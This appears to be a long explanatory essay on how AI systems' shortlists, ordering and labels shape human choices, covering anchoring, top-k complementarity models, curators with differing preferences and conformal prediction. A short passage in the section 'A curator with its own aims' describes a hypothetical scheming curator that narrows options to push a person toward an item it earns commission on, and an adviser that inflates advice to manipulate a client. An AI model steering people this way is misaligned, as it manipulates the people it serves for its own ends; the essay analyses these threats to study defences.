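# Choosing among AI-proposed options: when the interface supports human judgment and when it steers it

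## How choosing from AI proposals works and where steering can enter

Many AI systems produce several options and leave a person to choose one. A search engine returns a ranked page of results and the reader clicks one. Hiring software screens several hundred applications and passes a dozen names to a recruiter. Midjourney, an image generator, answers each written prompt with four images, according to its *Getting Started Guide*. Chatbots sometimes offer two drafts of a reply. In June 2025, OpenAI gave Codex, its programming agent, a "Best of N" feature that writes several solutions to one task so the programmer can pick the best. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) may propose two or three plans and wait for approval before acting on one.

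Choosing from AI proposals is appealing because the person keeps the final say, but the system supplies the options, their order and their wording. The choice may therefore depend more on how the system selected and presented the options than on the person's judgment. Designers and researchers disagree about how often this happens and what to do about it.

Here, a candidate is any option the system proposes, such as an image, a diagnosis or a job applicant. The shortlist is the set of candidates the person sees, drawn from a larger pool.

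### From pool to pick

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) give a simple model of this process in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* An algorithm ranks *n* items and shows its top *k*, and a person picks one of those. The algorithm decides alone when *k* is 1, and the person does when *k* equals *n*. The interesting cases are in between, where each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, the algorithm has learned from a large set of medical records, while the doctor has talked to the patient.

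Commercial systems add stages, and Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes three. A fast first model narrows the pool, in YouTube's case from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model scores the remaining items and selects about ten to display. A final re-ranking step adjusts the list, for instance by removing items the user has disliked or moving fresher ones up.

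The operator's interests can influence more than one of these stages. Google's *Scoring* warns that the choice of what to measure can change the ranking dramatically, and that the risks include promoting click-bait and overly long content. Re-ranking also serves business objectives, which *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, says include monetization, diversity and fairness. The screen doesn't show users which of these factors determined an item's rank.

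Generative systems differ slightly because they have no stored pool of options. The pool is everything the model could have written or drawn for that prompt, and generating four images narrows it to those four. This selection is harder to check because a user can't go back through the images that were never generated the way a sceptical recruiter can go back through rejected applications.

Once the candidates have been shortlisted, the interface adds titles, summaries, scores, labels or reasons, and the person picks one. The user may then act on the pick. Midjourney's *Upscalers*, for example, describes buttons that separate a favourite from the grid of four so that it can be enlarged. The system may also record the pick and use it to shape later options. Midjourney's *Personalization* describes a feature for Version 6 of the model in which users choose between pairs of images, and those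 choices influence the images they get later.

### Inclusion, order and description

The system influences the user's choice through which options it includes, the order in which it lists them, and how it describes or emphasises them.

None of this is specific to AI. Behavioural scientists call the way a set of options is put to a person "choice architecture", and *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) divides its tools into those for deciding what to present and those for deciding how to present it. The EU's Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction, defining a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information, or otherwise determines its "relative order or prominence" (Council of the European Union, 2022).

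Inclusion has the strongest effect of the three, because a person who can't add options can't choose a candidate missing from the shortlist, however good it is. Order has a weaker effect. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026), a paper on fair ranking, uses a standard model that covers both. In this model, the chance that a user buys an item is the chance that the item suits the user multiplied by the chance that the user examines it. The chance of examination depends only on the item's place in the list and drops to zero past the last place displayed. In an invented example, an item suits 60% of users. If 90% of users examine the top place, 54% buy the item there. If 30% examine the eighth place, 18% buy the same item there. Nobody buys it if it isn't displayed.

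The gap between 54% and 18% is a position effect, a change in a candidate's chance of being picked that comes only from its place in the list.

Description and emphasis include a "best match" label, a confidence score, a larger picture, a longer write-up, or a box that is already ticked. These can draw the eye, as a high position does. They can also change what the person thinks of a candidate after a careful look, as can a ranking if the person takes it as the system's opinion. This second effect is anchoring, the pull of the system's ranking or suggestion on the person's own assessment. In psychology, an anchor is an initial piece of information that distorts later judgment, and *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) counts AI-assisted decisions among those prone to anchoring.

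Position effects and anchoring are easy to confuse because both can produce the same click data. Someone who stops reading after the second result shows a position effect but no anchoring. They would show anchoring if they studied all ten results and rated the first more highly because the system put it first.

Researchers have written anchoring into their models in more than one way. Donahue and colleagues use a weight *w* between 0 and 1. They treat the person's ranking of the items as a noisy copy of some reference order, and the further a ranking lies from the reference, the less likely the person is to arrive at it. Distance here is the number of pairs of items that stand in the opposite order. With anchoring, it becomes a weighted average:

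distance = (1 − *w*) × (distance from the true order) + *w* × (distance from the system's order)

The person's mistakes are unrelated to the system's when *w* = 0, but when *w* = 1 the person accepts the system's order as correct and so repeats its errors.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) starts instead from an ideally rational decision-maker, who combines prior beliefs, the facts of the case and the AI's output. It defines anchoring as giving the AI's output more weight than this decision-maker would. An accurate system should move a sensible doctor somewhat. With Donahue and colleagues' weight, that movement counts as anchoring, whereas under this definition only the excess does. People who disagree about whether anchoring is bad may therefore be using different definitions.

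### A test for steering

Steering is a shift of the person's pick toward what the system favours, caused by how candidates are selected, ordered or described and not by their merit for that person. To measure it, one needs something to compare with. A workable test is:

steering toward a candidate = P(person picks it | actual presentation) − P(person picks it | neutral presentation)

The neutral presentation shows the same candidates in random order and describes them equally. Random order spreads any preference for the top of the list evenly across the candidates. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) relies on this in experiments where AI agents choose among songs. Each agent sees a fresh shuffle, so a preference for early positions falls on different songs and can't favour any one of them.

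A hypothetical writing assistant offers three drafts of a letter. It puts draft A, the draft it ranks highest, first and labels it "recommended". One large group of users sees this version, and a similar group sees the drafts in shuffled order without the label.

| Draft | Neutral presentation | Actual presentation | Steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (system's favourite) | 40% | 58% | +18 |
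| B | 35% | 27% | −8 |
| C | 25% | 15% | −10 |

The last column sums to zero because everyone picks exactly one draft, so whatever A gains, B and C lose. The neutral group's choices can also help to divide A's 18-point gain between position and label. Suppose its members picked A 50% of the time when the shuffle put it first, 39% when second and 31% when third, which averages to the 40% in the table. Then always putting A first accounts for 10 of the 18 points and the label accounts for the other 8, assuming that the order of B and C makes no difference.

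Ordinary usage logs can't replace the neutral group. Live systems tend to place stronger items higher, so a drop in clicks down the page reflects both position and item quality. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for short-term jobs, gives this caution about its own position estimates because the order within its lists was not random. If some of the data comes from shuffled lists, researchers can estimate the position effect and correct the rest, as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) does with ratings of AI responses.

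The test has a large limitation: it holds the shortlist fixed, so it detects the effects of order and description but not of which options were included. If the assistant could have offered a draft D that most users would have preferred, but didn't, nobody can pick D under either presentation, and the test doesn't detect the omission. Measuring the effect of inclusion requires a different comparison, ideally with what people pick when they see the whole pool. That is feasible for forty job applicants but not for a billion videos. An easier substitute is to change the selection rule, for example by removing monetization from it, and measure how much people's picks change.

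Even a shuffled list is not strictly neutral. Johnson and colleagues argue that "there is no neutral architecture", since any way of presenting a choice influences it. Each user still sees some draft first, and if users assume that the first is the best, the shuffle misleads them too, though it doesn't favour the same draft every time. Random order is useful as a baseline for measuring steering, but it would often make a poor product. For example, a search engine that shuffled its results would show no steering against that baseline, but it would be nearly useless.

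### When steering helps

A search engine that steers people toward its top result helps them when that result is the right choice, so steering and harm need to be measured separately.

In another invented case, a system lists three possible diagnoses for each patient, with the one it recommends labelled and placed at the top. When the recommended diagnosis is right, doctors pick it 60% of the time from a neutral list and 80% of the time from the system's list. When it is wrong, they pick it 20% of the time from the neutral list and 40% from the system's list, and their picks of the correct diagnosis fall from 60% to 45%. In both situations, steering adds 20 points to how often doctors pick the recommended diagnosis.

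The effect on patients depends on how often the system is right. If its favourite is correct for 70% of them, the share of correct picks rises from 60% to 69.5% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 45). If it is correct for only 40%, the share falls from 60% to 59%. The break-even point is about 43%. Even at 70%, the patients whose diagnosis the system got wrong are less likely to be diagnosed correctly than with a neutral list, which the average does not show.

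A designer might also aim for complementarity, where the person and the system together do better than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) frames this as the goal for human-AI teams. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines it as a yes-or-no property relative to a particular task and dataset, so a team can have it in one hospital but not in another. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use a weaker condition they call uplift, in which every type of user does better with the system than without it, even if they don't do better than the system alone.

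Suppose the doctors above would also reach 60% with no list. With the system they reach 69.5%, but always choosing the system's top-ranked option would reach 70%. The system therefore improves the doctors' accuracy substantially, but the pair still falls just short of complementarity.

### Answer tasks and taste tasks

All of those calculations required a correct diagnosis for each patient. We call this an answer task, meaning that one candidate is right or best no matter who chooses. Song and colleagues treat it as a special case in which only one item has any value, and give the best route between two places as an example.

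Choosing among the three letters is a taste task. In Song and colleagues' example, Alice prefers horror films and Bob prefers comedies, so no film is the correct one for both, and a better pick can only mean one that better fits what the particular person values. Alice can still choose badly by her own standards, because people misjudge their own preferences, which Song and colleagues model as seeing them through noise. A good shortlist can prevent such a mistake.

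Showing that it did is hard. Without an answer key, a researcher has to rely on signs such as whether Alice is still content a week later, or whether she would choose the same film again. The standard may also be unclear. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) mentions personal preference, innovation potential and creativity as aims someone might have when choosing among AI-generated designs, and these could easily lead to different choices.

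Many real tasks involve both finding the best option and deciding what counts as best. Song and colleagues class the search for the most suitable job applicant as a task with a single best item, which holds if everyone agrees on what the job needs. Often two managers disagree about that, and then part of the choice is a value judgment that greater accuracy can't settle.

How much steering a person should accept depends on whether the choice has a correct answer independent of their preferences. A doctor has reason to consider an accurate diagnostic system's suggestion because the system is often right about the patient's condition. The draft that a writing assistant ranks highest deserves weight only as a guess about what the writer would like.

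### Four views on what to build

People can accept all of this and still want different interfaces. One view is that a shortlist aids judgment because it removes poor options and lets people use their own knowledge to choose among the rest. A stronger version is that a shortlist helps more when people can't choose anything outside it, because they are often wrong about when to do so. Critics reply that ranked proposals steer people toward the system's top-ranked option and leave them with a final say in name only. A fourth view is that a system should give evidence about the options but no recommendation, because a recommendation acts as what *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls a "moving anchor".

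## When picking from a shortlist beats the person or the AI alone

People who favour shortlists argue that a person and an AI system tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's even if neither is better overall. A shortlist also makes the task manageable, since most people can compare two applications but nobody can read four hundred with care.

Donahue and colleagues modeled the argument about mistakes mathematically. Their top-*k* model is an answer task in which the person looks for a single best item and can choose only from the list. They ask when this achieves complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

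### Rankings with mistakes in them

The model needs a way to describe how a fairly good judge goes wrong. Donahue and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. Each pair of items in the wrong order is one pairwise error, and a ranking's probability falls with each error:

P(ranking) = exp(−φ × number of pairwise errors) / *Z*

Here φ (phi) is the judge's accuracy, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 0 the judge ranks at random. At φ = 1 each extra error makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. The system and the person each have their own φ.

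The smallest interesting case has three items, which we can call 1, 2 and 3 from best to worst, and a list of two. Let both judges have φ = 1 and make their errors independently. *Z* is then about 2.06, and the six possible rankings look like this:

| Ranking | Pairwise errors | Probability | List if the system ranks this way | Chance the person then picks item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0 | 48.6% | 1 and 2 | 73.1% |
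| 1-3-2 | 1 | 17.9% | 1 and 3 | 84.4% |
| 2-1-3 | 1 | 17.9% | 1 and 2 | 73.1% |
| 2-3-1 | 2 | 6.6% | 2 and 3 | 0% |
| 3-1-2 | 2 | 6.6% | 1 and 3 | 84.4% |
| 3-2-1 | 3 | 2.4% | 2 and 3 | 0% |

Working alone, either judge picks the best item when they rank it first, which happens in the top two rows, or 66.5% of the time. The last column comes from the same probabilities. The person places 1 above 2 in three of the six rankings, which together have a 73.1% chance, and 1 above 3 in three, which together have an 84.4% chance. Multiplying the third column by the fifth and adding the results shows that the two judges together are right 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for either alone.

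### Why good events outweigh bad ones

Donahue and colleagues explain the gain by comparing the team with the system alone. In a "good event", the person picks the best item even though the system ranked another first. In a "bad event", the system ranked the best item first but the person picks another. The team beats the system when good events are more likely than bad ones. In the example, good events have a probability of 18.64% and bad events 15.87%, and the difference accounts for the whole gain of 2.77 percentage points.

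All of that gain comes from lists containing items 1 and 3. When the list is 1 and 2, the person corrects a wrong choice by the system exactly as often as they override a correct one, about 13% of the time each. When the list is 1 and 3, they correct a wrong choice twice as often as they override a correct one. In this example, the person helps by noticing when the system's top choice is very bad.

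The general proof matches every good event with a bad one by swapping the best item with the item the system ranked first, in both judges' rankings. Swapping back recovers the good event. For example, if the system ranks 3-1-2 and the person ranks 1-2-3, the list is 1 and 3, and the person rightly picks 1. After the swap, the system ranks 1-3-2 and the person ranks 3-2-1, so the person wrongly picks 3. The good event has two pairwise errors in total, compared with four in the bad event, which makes the good event about 7.4 times as likely.

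Some matches are less lopsided, but with a list of two, the bad event is never more likely than the good one if both judges are equally accurate. In any good event, the system ranked the best item second, so the swap removes exactly one error from the system's ranking, and it adds at least one to the person's. This gives Theorem 1: with equal accuracy, independent errors and two items shown from a pool of three or more, the person and the system together always do better than either alone.

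The result doesn't depend heavily on the Mallows model. Donahue and colleagues also ran simulations in which each judge sees every item's value with random noise added. When the two judges were equally accurate, picking from a shortlist of two again beat either judge alone.

In the three-item example, picking from the list also works as well as any other way of combining the two opinions. Someone who saw both complete rankings and weighed them perfectly would still find the best item 69.3% of the time. So a person who sees two options in no particular order, and trusts their own judgment, does just as well without knowing which one the system preferred. This is a strong argument for showing people an unranked list, at least when the person and the system are about equally good judges.

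### What anchoring does to the gain

Theorem 1 requires the person's errors to be independent of the system's, and they often won't be. A doctor and a diagnostic system may have learned from the same textbooks, or the person may anchor on the order in which the system lists the options.

Theorem 2 shows that a fully anchored person (*w* = 1), who treats the system's order as the truth but makes mistakes in following it, always makes the outcome worse than the system alone, whatever the accuracy of either and however long the list. In the example, this person departs from the system's first choice 26.9% of the time, whether or not that choice is right. The system ranks the best item first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time, so the departures lose 17.9 percentage points of accuracy and regain only 6.6. The team's accuracy therefore drops to 55.2%.

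A person who obediently took the first item every time would score 66.5%, the same as the system. The fully anchored person scores lower because they still exercise judgment, but that judgment no longer contains any independent information.

Milder anchoring does less damage, but *w* of about 0.22 is enough to erase the gain of 2.77 points. In the same example, the team scores 66.1% at *w* = 0.25 and 62.4% at *w* = 0.5. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found that anchored people generally need shorter lists, and sometimes the best length is one, which leaves the choice to the system.

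Experts can anchor strongly on AI predictions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI prediction on screen. The prediction counted for nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold followed a mistaken AI prediction to the wrong side. The paper also cites earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of cancer risk in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way.

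All of these figures are above 0.22, but they measure how far a number moves towards advice, while *w* describes how a ranking forms. Moving halfway towards an independent and equally good adviser is also roughly what a sensible person should do. In the Mallows version of anchoring, however, any weight on the system's order is taken from the weight on the true order, so the person gives up some of their own knowledge. Someone who kept their own knowledge and added the system's would do no worse than 69.3%. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have measured *w* itself.

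### When the system is clearly better

If the system's accuracy rises to φ = 2 while the person's stays at 1, the system alone finds the best item 86.7% of the time, and its list of two contains that item 98.4% of the time. Yet the team picks the best item only 73.3% of the time. That is better than the 66.5% the person would manage alone, but much worse than leaving the decision to the system.

A better procedure wouldn't help. Even someone who saw both complete rankings and weighed them perfectly would always pick the system's first choice, because a ranking with a φ of 1 never outweighs one with a φ of 2.

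| Three items, two shown | System alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Equal accuracy, *w* = 0.25 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| Equal accuracy, *w* = 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 55.2% |
| System better, independent errors | 86.7% | 66.5% | 73.3% |
| Person better, independent errors | 66.5% | 86.7% | 82.3% |

When a person is right 66.5% of the time, the person and the AI system together do better than either alone only if the system's own accuracy falls in a narrow range, between about 58.7% and 70.4%. The system can therefore help even when it is almost eight points less accurate than the person, but it should decide alone once it is about four points more accurate.

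The window is lopsided because the person picks last. Once the system is decent, its list nearly always contains the best item, so improving it further changes little, while a better person improves the pick itself. The team does better when the more accurate judge makes the final pick (Donahue and colleagues' Lemma 4), which is why the last row of the table shows 82.3% and the row above it 73.3%. (The printed lemma swaps the two roles, but the accompanying explanation and the calculation are correct.) The strong person would still do better alone, because the weak system leaves the best item off the list 9% of the time.

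Experiments with real people fit this picture fairly well. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks that result down by whether the person or the AI was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was the better judge, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. These studies cover many kinds of collaboration besides shortlists, so they support the general pattern more than the exact window.

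The model may overstate the benefit of strong systems, because it assumes that people try equally hard whatever the system's quality. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) studied seven clinical cases and found a "dominance trap", in which people lose the habit of correcting an algorithm that far outperforms them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. However, Campagner et al. also found that a team can outperform both the person and the AI alone even when people over-trust the AI, as long as the two tend to fail on different cases.

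### How well AI systems now choose

Whether a person should pick therefore depends on how well they pick compared with the AI, and AI systems have improved quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carried them out. This separated skill at choosing from skill at programming. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help.

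Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

Nobody can convert 2.3 into a value of φ, and the study didn't test experts choosing from a model's proposals. Still, it gives some reason to think that the system has left the narrow window for this kind of work, and that an expert who overrules its choice of experiment would more often do harm than good. Models also improve quickly, so if four points of accuracy separate a useful human pick from a harmful one, an interface that suits this year's model may not suit next year's.

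Some details in the same study favour keeping a person involved. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. This kind of mistake differs from the ones people make, and a person reviewing the model's work might catch it. Withholding the scoring method roughly halved the efficiency of the two models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested this way, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Every task also came with the research problem already chosen.

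Models still seem to trail experienced researchers at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in each of 92 pairs on AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. The task is close to a person choosing from a shortlist of two. But the researchers' preferences served as the answer key, so a model with better judgment than theirs would also have lost marks.

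### A curator that disagrees with the person

So far, the true ranking of the options has been the same for the system and the person. Song and colleagues drop this assumption and treat the system as a curator that narrows the options according to preferences that may differ from the person's. The person often does best with a curator whose preferences don't exactly match their own.

The paper's example has three driving routes. Alice's true preference order is 1, 2, 3, but when she chooses alone, she mistakes route 2 for the best 10% of the time. Google Maps shows her only routes 1 and 3, which she never confuses, so she always picks route 1. A curator that ranked the routes as she does would have shown her routes 1 and 2, which she sometimes confuses.

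The example is limited because a system that could always identify Alice's best route could show her only that one. But the effect also occurs when the curator is unreliable. In the three-item case with φ = 1 for both, a curator whose order is 1-3-2 raises the person's accuracy to 74.0%, compared with 69.3% for a curator whose order is 1-2-3. The person and the disagreeing curator make different mistakes, and the mistakes that reach the list are easy for the person to spot.

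Only some kinds of disagreement between the person and the AI help. Song and colleagues prove that when only the favourite item has any value, the best curator ranks it first and the other items in the reverse of the person's order. The worst curator ranks the strongest rival first and the favourite last, which would cut the person's accuracy to 25.5% in the three-item case.

The benefit also shrinks if the second-best item is nearly as good as the best. Suppose item 3 is worthless and item 2 is worth some fraction of item 1. The disagreeing curator leads people to item 1 more often, but when they miss it, they are more likely to end up with item 3. Once item 2 is worth more than about 42% of item 1, the curator that agrees with the person is better. The disagreeing curator may therefore be worth having for a medical diagnosis, but probably not for picking an evening's film, where several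 choices would do.

A single curator usually serves many people, who also disagree with each other. Song and colleagues therefore use uplift, which requires every type of user to gain; a higher average isn't enough. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the curator that maximises total benefit will serve the majority and leave the minority worse off. Some randomness in what the curator shows can help, since people who want the unusual item will choose it when it appears and everyone else can mostly ignore it.

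Sometimes no curator can achieve uplift, for instance when people's favourites are too varied to fit on one short list. Finding out whether such a curator exists is computationally hard in general. Song and colleagues tested the idea on about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, with a menu of three kinds chosen from five and simulated mistakes added to each person's choice. Once people became accurate enough about their own tastes, the share who gained from any single menu fell. So the case for a shared shortlist weakens as people know their own tastes better.

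### A curator with its own aims

In both models, the system may make mistakes or have different preferences from the person, but it doesn't try to steer the person's choice by predicting how they will react to the list. Without anchoring, both models also treat the list as an unordered set, so they leave out position effects.

A scheming curator could exploit Song and colleagues' result. Suppose it earns a commission on item 2. On their own, the person in the three-item example picks item 2 about 24% of the time, but they pick it 73% of the time if the curator shows only items 2 and 3. The person is not anchored and is judging independently, but the easy comparison that helped Alice now works against them.

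Economists have studied a related problem called delegated choice, in which an informed but self-interested agent proposes an option to someone who knows less (described in the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, 2025). In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) studied an agent that examines *n* candidates and proposes the one it likes best. They found that the person can protect their own interests simply by announcing in advance the minimum quality they will accept. With a well-chosen minimum, the person can expect at least half of what they would get by examining all *n* candidates themselves, no matter how far the agent's interests differ from theirs.

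Half is the worst case, and the person can do much better. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a value to the person drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent's preferences are unrelated to the person's. The person would expect a value of 0.91 if they chose for themselves, and 0.50 if they accepted whatever the agent proposed. If they refused anything below 0.72, they would expect 0.83, even counting the times when nothing qualifies and they get nothing.

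The defence requires the person to judge accurately how good a proposal is, which people in the other two models can't do. General scepticism of the system is a weaker protection. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that knows how much weight its advice will carry. If a client thinks a house is worth 40 and always meets the adviser halfway, an adviser who wants them to settle on 50 can say 60, so the client ends up at 50 despite discounting the advice by half. The person in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model is protected by being able to turn down everything on offer, which someone who has to pick from the list can't do.

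## The case for allowing picks only from the system's shortlist

Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems argue that requiring people to pick from a list, with no way to reject every option, can make them more accurate on answer tasks.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, point out that most decision support systems suggest one answer and leave the expert to decide whether to follow it. That only works if the expert can tell when the system is right, and its accuracy varies from case to case. Researchers have tried showing people confidence scores and explanations, but nobody has found a dependable way to prevent misplaced trust. If people are bad at judging when to trust the system, a good design shouldn't depend on that judgment.

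The proposed system therefore uses a strict shortlist, which shows a few possible answers and makes the expert choose one of them. A lenient shortlist suggests the same answers but also accepts others. With a strict shortlist, experts use their own knowledge to compare the options and never have to decide whether to trust the system. Straitouri and colleagues compare the strict shortlist to the automatic systems that normally stop pilots from taking certain actions. They add that the expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

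The expert will always be wrong when the list omits the right answer, so the designer needs to control how often that happens. Conformal prediction is one way to do this.

### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a shortlist of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The designer picks a tolerable error rate, α (alpha). With α = 0.2, the list should contain the right answer at least 80% of the time.

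The method needs a classifier that scores every possible answer from 0 to 1. It also needs a calibration set of cases with known answers that the classifier didn't train on. Suppose the task is to say which of 16 things a photo shows, and the calibration set has nine photos.

1. For each calibration photo, subtract the classifier's score for the right answer from 1. The result is called the conformal score, and it is high when the classifier was badly wrong. Say the nine results, in order, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.93.
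2. Multiply the number of photos plus one by 1 − α, and round up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.80. Statisticians call this a quantile.
3. For a new photo, list every answer whose conformal score is no higher than the threshold. In this case, that means every answer to which the classifier gives at least 0.20.

If the classifier scores a blurry photo 0.46 for cat, 0.31 for dog, 0.15 for bear and almost nothing for the rest, the shortlist is cat and dog. If it scores a clear photo 0.97 for dog, the shortlist is just dog. The shortlist gets longer when the classifier's confidence is lower.

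The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. The right answer for the new photo also has a conformal score, and if the new photo is the same sort of photo as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of the ten places it is no higher than the threshold, so the right answer makes the list. In general, with *m* calibration cases and no tied scores:

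1 − α ≤ P(the right answer is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1)

This probability is called coverage. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, although the lists will then be long. It requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so a hospital that buys a different scanner would need to calibrate again.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With nine photos, a particular system's coverage has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 120 photos and a 90% target, the standard deviation is under 3 points. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore concludes that the method remains valuable in medicine if the calibration set is large enough.

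### How long the list should be

Changing α changes the list. For the blurry photo:

| α | Threshold | Answers listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | cat, dog, bear |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | cat, dog |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | cat |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | none |

(When the list comes out empty, the researchers let people choose from all the answers.)

A shorter list is easier to choose from but more often omits the right answer. When people can pick only from the list, their accuracy is the list's coverage (how often it includes the right answer) multiplied by how often they pick that answer when it is there. For example, using invented figures, long lists with 98% coverage and 80% correct picks when the answer is there would give an overall accuracy of 78.4%. Medium lists with 93% coverage and 92% correct picks would give 85.6%, and short lists with 85% coverage and 98% correct picks would give 83.3%. The medium lists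 are best here, even though they make a correct answer impossible in 7% of cases.

The best α depends on how people behave, so the designer has to estimate or measure it. The 2022 paper used a mathematical model of the expert and tested the system on simulated experts, who made about 80% fewer errors with it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tuned the system on real answers instead of using a model.

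That could take a lot of answers, because a calibration set of 120 photos allows 120 different thresholds. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. They assume that a person who finds the right answer on one list would also have found it on any shorter list that still contained it. It follows that a person who misses the right answer on a list that contains it would also have missed it on any longer one.

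Suppose the photo shows a dog, and the classifier ranks cat first, dog second and bear third. Someone who sees all three and picks dog would also have picked dog from a list of cat and dog. They would have been wrong with a list of only cat, which leaves out dog. So from one answer we can infer whether they would have been right with any list of up to three items, but not with longer ones. If they had wrongly picked bear, they would also have been wrong with every longer list.

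The search always tries the middle threshold among those still unknown, so each answer settles at least half of them. It needs about seven answers to learn something about all 120 thresholds, while a standard search would need 120. After each pass, the algorithm drops any threshold that is clearly less accurate than another, then repeats the process with the rest.

No experiment can check this assumption directly, because someone who has seen a photo with one list can't see it fresh with another. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with shorter lists that contain the right answer, and it held except for very easy images. They also scrambled people's successes and failures across lists for every image to break the assumption. The search still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below that of the best threshold.

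### The image study

In the main test, 2,751 participants recruited online gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photos. The photos fell into 16 categories, such as chair, truck and bear, and had enough visual noise that people recognised them only some of the time. For each photo, the researchers worked out every list that any threshold could produce and collected answers for all of them, so they could compare every setting afterwards. Some participants had a strict list, and others had a lenient one with an "Other" option that let them name something else.

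The classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time, and people alone 76.0%. With the best settings, people using the strict list were more accurate than either, a result called complementarity. The strict list also beat the lenient one at every competitive setting. At very high values of α the two versions converged, because more lists were empty, and an empty list left people choosing from all 16 categories.

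This is surprising, since the lenient list offers everything the strict one does and more. In the appendix, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez consistently find more cases where people in the lenient group got the answer wrong when it was on the list than cases where they got it right when it wasn't.

That comparison makes the "Other" button look slightly worse than it is, because the second count includes people who stayed on the list and picked the wrong item, a mistake they could also have made with a strict list. But the difference in accuracy between the groups supports the same conclusion. Unless the button changed people's behaviour in some other way, they must have lost more accuracy by leaving good lists than they gained by leaving bad ones.

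A hypothetical example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 950 cases out of 1,000, and people who stay on it then pick correctly 90% of the time. In the other 50 cases, they leave the list 30 times and find the right answer 20 times. If they also leave the list in 23 of the 950 cases, they lose about 21 correct answers, more than the 20 they gained. As the list gets better, people have to be more selective about leaving it.

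The study covers only one task and one set of images, and its participants, whom the paper calls experts, were ordinary internet users. Part of the gain also comes from lists with only one item, where a strict design leaves the person nothing to decide. A more accurate classifier would produce more of these lists. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the best lists might sometimes contain either one answer or all of them, in which case the design would be a rule for dividing the work between the machine and the person.

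### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with many steps, where each choice affects the next, in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). They had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, while fire may spread from the others to their neighbours. The aim is to finish with as many healthy tiles as possible.

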